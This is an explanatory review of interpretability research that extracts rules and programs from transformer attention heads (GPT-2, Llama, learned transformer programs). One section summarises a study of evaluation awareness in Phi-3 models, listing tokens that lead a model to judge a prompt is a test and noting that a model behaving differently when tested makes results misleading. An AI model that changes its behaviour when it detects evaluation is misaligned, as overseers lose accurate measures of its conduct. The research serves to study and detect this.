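*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to extract rules from a language model. It studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. At each token, a head divides its attention among that token and all earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. The head then passes on a mix of information from those tokens in proportion to their shares.

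The individual numbers that enter and leave a head rarely mean anything to a person. Friedman and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x_i = \sum_j f_j(x_i)\, d_j + \text{error}$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers for token $i$, $d_j$ is the list that represents feature $j$, and $f_j(x_i)$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active on that token. Most features have an activation of zero. The dictionary for the heads' inputs has 24,576 features. Friedman and colleagues trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 features for each head's outputs.

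Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues instead calculated from the head's weights which input features lead to a given output feature, using two scores:

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u \qquad\qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

The list $u$ represents the output feature, and $W_V$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the head learned in training. The value score measures how much input feature $k$ raises the output feature once its token receives attention. The attention score measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current token directs attention to feature $k$ at an earlier one. The activation of the output feature at token $t$ is then

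$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\,\text{value}(k)\Big), \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\,\text{attn}(q,k)\Big)$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ receives and $\sigma$ typically replaces negative values with zero. Three kinds of rule follow from these formulas.

| Rule | What happens | Example from the first layer |
|---|---|---|
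| Skip-gram | An earlier word and the current word together activate the feature, whatever comes between them. | "If" followed later by "then" |
| Absence | A certain earlier word weakens the feature. | "twitter" in a web address that ends in "com" |
| Counting | The effect depends on how often a word has occurred. | "games" occurring several times |

The skip-gram rules can contain contextual synonyms. For example, one first-layer feature is active in passages about cars. Its highest-scoring earlier words include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and its current words include "sober", "cruise" and "seat". The full rule joins all such pairs with "or", so "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat" have a similar effect on the feature. Unlike the Neural Programmer's trigger lists, the rule specifies which words must occur together and in what order.

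An absence rule can work even if the suppressing word contributes almost nothing directly. One feature is normally active at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends to "://". Suppose "://" has a weight of 7 and the other tokens have a total weight of 13, so "://" receives 7/20 of the attention, or 0.35. If the address also contains "twitter" with a weight of 15, that share falls to 7/35, or 0.2, and the feature weakens. The actual value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so it suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

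Someone reading the passages that activate this feature most would probably miss the rule. They would have no reason to notice that "Twitter" is missing, since thousands of other words are missing too.

An attention head can count a repeated word by dividing its attention between the word's occurrences and the start of the text. Suppose the start has a weight of 4 and each occurrence of "games" has a weight of 1. One occurrence gets 1/5 of the attention, two get 2/6 and three get 3/7, or about 0.43. A feature that activates when this share is at least 0.4 is then active only from the third occurrence. Friedman and colleagues found a few counting rules in GPT-2 but didn't estimate how common they are.

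### How well do the rules describe GPT-2?

The input dictionary allows about 604 million pairs of an earlier and a current feature. To reduce this number, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores for each output feature, and for each of those the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs once by the product of the two scores and once by a gradient-based estimate of how much each pair affected the output feature on a small set of texts. The gradient ranking needed fewer pairs to find most of the active cases, but it also produced more false positives.

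Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 output features from each head, or 14,400 in all. For each feature, they collected the 100 prefixes (passages cut off at a certain token) that activated it most and 100 random prefixes in which it was inactive, though the paper's appendix gives 150 of each. They then used the rules to predict whether the feature was active. They conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well.

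The rules did worse in later layers, which also needed more of them. A pattern there may involve three or more words, but each skip-gram rule has only two parts. The features that enter a later layer also don't correspond to single words. Expressing a later layer's rule in words would mean replacing each feature with its own rules from the previous layer, so the description would grow with every layer. GPT-2 also has feed-forward layers between its attention layers, which the rules don't cover.

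No one could read the whole set anyway. With 144 heads, 2,048 output features per head and 100 rules per feature, the attention layers alone would need about 29 million rules. A developer could still look up the rules for one feature if someone had already worked out what that feature does.

The test is fairly easy because it compares the clearest examples of a feature with random text. Hardly any random passage contains a web address, so a rule that looked only for "://" and "com" would raise few false alarms. The rule fails on addresses that contain "twitter", but these would rarely come up. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours recall (the share of active cases that the rules find) over precision (the share of the rules' positive predictions that are right).

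Using equal numbers of active and inactive prefixes also makes precision look better. Suppose the rules label 95% of the active prefixes and 5% of the inactive ones as active. On the balanced test, their precision is 95%. If the feature were active in only 1% of ordinary prefixes, 10,000 prefixes would include 100 active ones. The rules would label 95 of these and 495 inactive ones as active, so their precision would be 95/590, or about 16%.

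The evidence for absence rules is stronger in one respect because it includes an intervention. Friedman and colleagues took passages that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of a suppressing word to the beginning. On average, each extra copy weakened the feature's activation further, as the rule predicts.

It is less clear how common absence rules are. The abstract gives the share as over a quarter of first-layer features, the introduction as over a third of skip-gram features, and the results section as a majority, without naming a layer. These figures can all be true, because the appendix shows that the share rises in higher layers. But Friedman and colleagues checked only the highest-scoring pair for each feature, and they counted a feature as having an absence rule if the weights allowed for a suppressing word. In practice, only between 5% and 25% of the passages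 that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its suppressing word.

### Python programs in place of attention heads

An extracted description is easier to test if researchers can run it inside the model. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) asked another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python function for each attention head in four models. The prompt contained examples of where the head attended, and the function had to predict this from the sentence alone. The 1,664 functions cost about $150 in total.

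Hayes and colleagues scored each program by how much its predicted attention overlapped with the real attention. They took the smaller and larger of the two values at each token, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the first, a program that predicts all of it on the previous token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head scored 69% on average in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, although a table in the appendix lists 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

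For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, a program written for a different head fit better than the one written for it, so the method is closer to choosing the best match from a library of programs than to explaining each head. The library could still be useful, because a person can read a program such as "attend to the first token" in seconds.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced real attention with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. They also replaced 30–40% of the heads without much loss on six question-answering tests.

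But switching off the same heads was often almost as harmless. On the question-answering tests, GPT-2 did about equally well whether heads were replaced with programs or switched off, until about half of its heads were gone. The same was true of TinyLlama up to about a third. Hayes and colleagues suggest that many of the heads replaced first mainly attend to the first token and contribute little. Successfully replacing such a head is weak evidence that the program describes it well, just as a rule can have high fidelity by always predicting the most common output. The heads replaced later provide better evidence, because replacing them with programs worked better than switching them off.

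The programs also cover only half of what a head does. They determine where the head attends, while the original weights still determine what information it passes on. This may help explain why Hayes and colleagues found GPT-2's earlier layers harder to describe, whereas Friedman and colleagues had more trouble with later ones. The rules had to predict a head's output features, while the programs only had to predict where it attended.

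### A word list for a language model

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) contains the closest recent counterpart to the Neural Programmer's trigger lists, though it has nothing to do with tables. It lists the words that lead a model to judge that a prompt comes from a test. This matters because a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can make the results misleading.

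Singh and Chaudhary used two Phi-3 models, Mini and Medium, and 300 prompts written by a third model. Some prompts resembled tests, such as a probability question with options from A to D. Others presented a similar task as ordinary work, such as checking an exercise before adding it to a tutoring app. The Phi-3 models had to answer with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Singh and Chaudhary then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each token in the prompt contributed to the difference between the scores for these two words.

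They averaged the attributions over the dataset and dropped tokens that appeared fewer than three times. They called tokens with high positive scores "promoters" of the judgement that the prompt was a test, and tokens with strongly negative scores "inhibitors". These lists include the evidence against an output, which Mudrakarta and colleagues left out of theirs.

In Phi-3 Mini, the attributions concentrated on formatting, particularly the marks around multiple-choice options. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution signal, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns while the larger one relies more on context.

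A short word list would then describe the smaller model better than the larger one. This is plausible and fits the reasons the models gave for their judgements, but comparing two models can't establish a trend with size. More evenly spread attributions also don't prove that a model uses context, because it might respond to many separate surface cues, each with a small effect.

The choice of baseline adds another uncertainty. Singh and Chaudhary used a list of zeros as the baseline for every token. This setting worked badly on BERT when Bastings and colleagues planted rules and looked for them. Singh and Chaudhary also discarded the attributions for their own instructions around each prompt, so the remaining attributions don't have to add up to the change in the output.

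The lists are also limited to words that occur in the 300 prompts, which all came from one model and reflect how that model portrays a test. A fairer check would take prompts from real tests and real users, add or remove only the listed tokens, and count how often the judgement changed. This is much easier than for SQL because the answer is a single choice between two words.

### Networks built to be readable

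Another approach is to restrict a network from the start so that it can be converted exactly into rules. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this with a modified transformer. An ordinary transformer mixes all its information about each token in one long list of numbers, whereas the modified one stores it as separate named variables, such as the word, its position and the output of each attention head.

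Each head can read only certain variables, and a table determines where it attends. In one head, for example, position 5 matches position 4 and position 6 matches position 5, so the head copies something from the previous word. The feed-forward parts are also lookup tables. During training, the network uses probabilities over these discrete choices, much like the Neural Programmer's soft selection, and gradually sharpens them. At the end, a program converts the most probable choices into Python code that computes the same function as the final network.

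Friedman, Wettig and Chen tested this on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. Their network reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76.1. A standard transformer of similar size scored 70.5, and giving each word its most frequent label scored 66.2. The sentences had at most 32 words, and both networks were tiny by current standards.

The resulting code includes synonym lists. The network sorts its 10,000-word vocabulary into classes, and all words in a class have the same value for a given variable. One class includes "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England". Another includes "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", and a word that follows any member of this class is more likely to be labeled as a place. The network treats "Saturday" and "at" identically for this variable, although their meanings are unrelated. A developer can read the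 complete class and its effect on the output without using an attribution method.

The restrictions make the network harder to train. On short sequences, it reached over 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a list. On longer sequences with more symbols, it fell over 50 percentage points behind a standard transformer in the hardest setting. Friedman, Wettig and Chen could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks where training failed, so they suspect the main problem is the training method.

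Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retested the approach in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and found that even the high scores could be misleading. Earlier work had measured the share of output symbols that were correct. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the whole answer was correct.

| Task | Correct symbols | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
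| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Adding two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Some of the loss in accuracy occurs when the soft choices become discrete. In one addition network, the soft version answered 90.5% of test problems correctly, but the Python program extracted at the same point in training answered only 14.2% correctly. So code that exactly matches the final discrete network can be a poor description of the soft network from which the discrete one was made.

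Readable code did make one error easy to explain. A program that counts how often each symbol occurs scored perfectly on its test set but returned six when given seven copies of the symbol 4. Lee and colleagues found from the code that the program had counted correctly, but seven wasn't among its possible answers because no training example had required it. They added examples with higher counts and retrained five networks, and all five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. Checking every input gives a stronger guarantee than testing a sample, but it is feasible only for very small problems.

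The program for ranking symbols by frequency was much harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced how the program chose the second symbol and found that it added up many contributions to decide between 3 and 4.

| Contribution at the second position | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4 | 15.894 | 15.797 |
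| The count of 4 | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count was correct, but it lowered the score for 3 far more than the score for 4. That explains only one wrong symbol for one input. The whole program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues couldn't work out its general method for ranking symbols, even though they could read every line.

Transformers without these restrictions can also learn simple programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts such programs from networks trained on a single artificial task. It writes them in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The method often succeeded on networks that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data. A language model learns many tasks at once, and it is still unknown whether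 it contains a separate small program for each.
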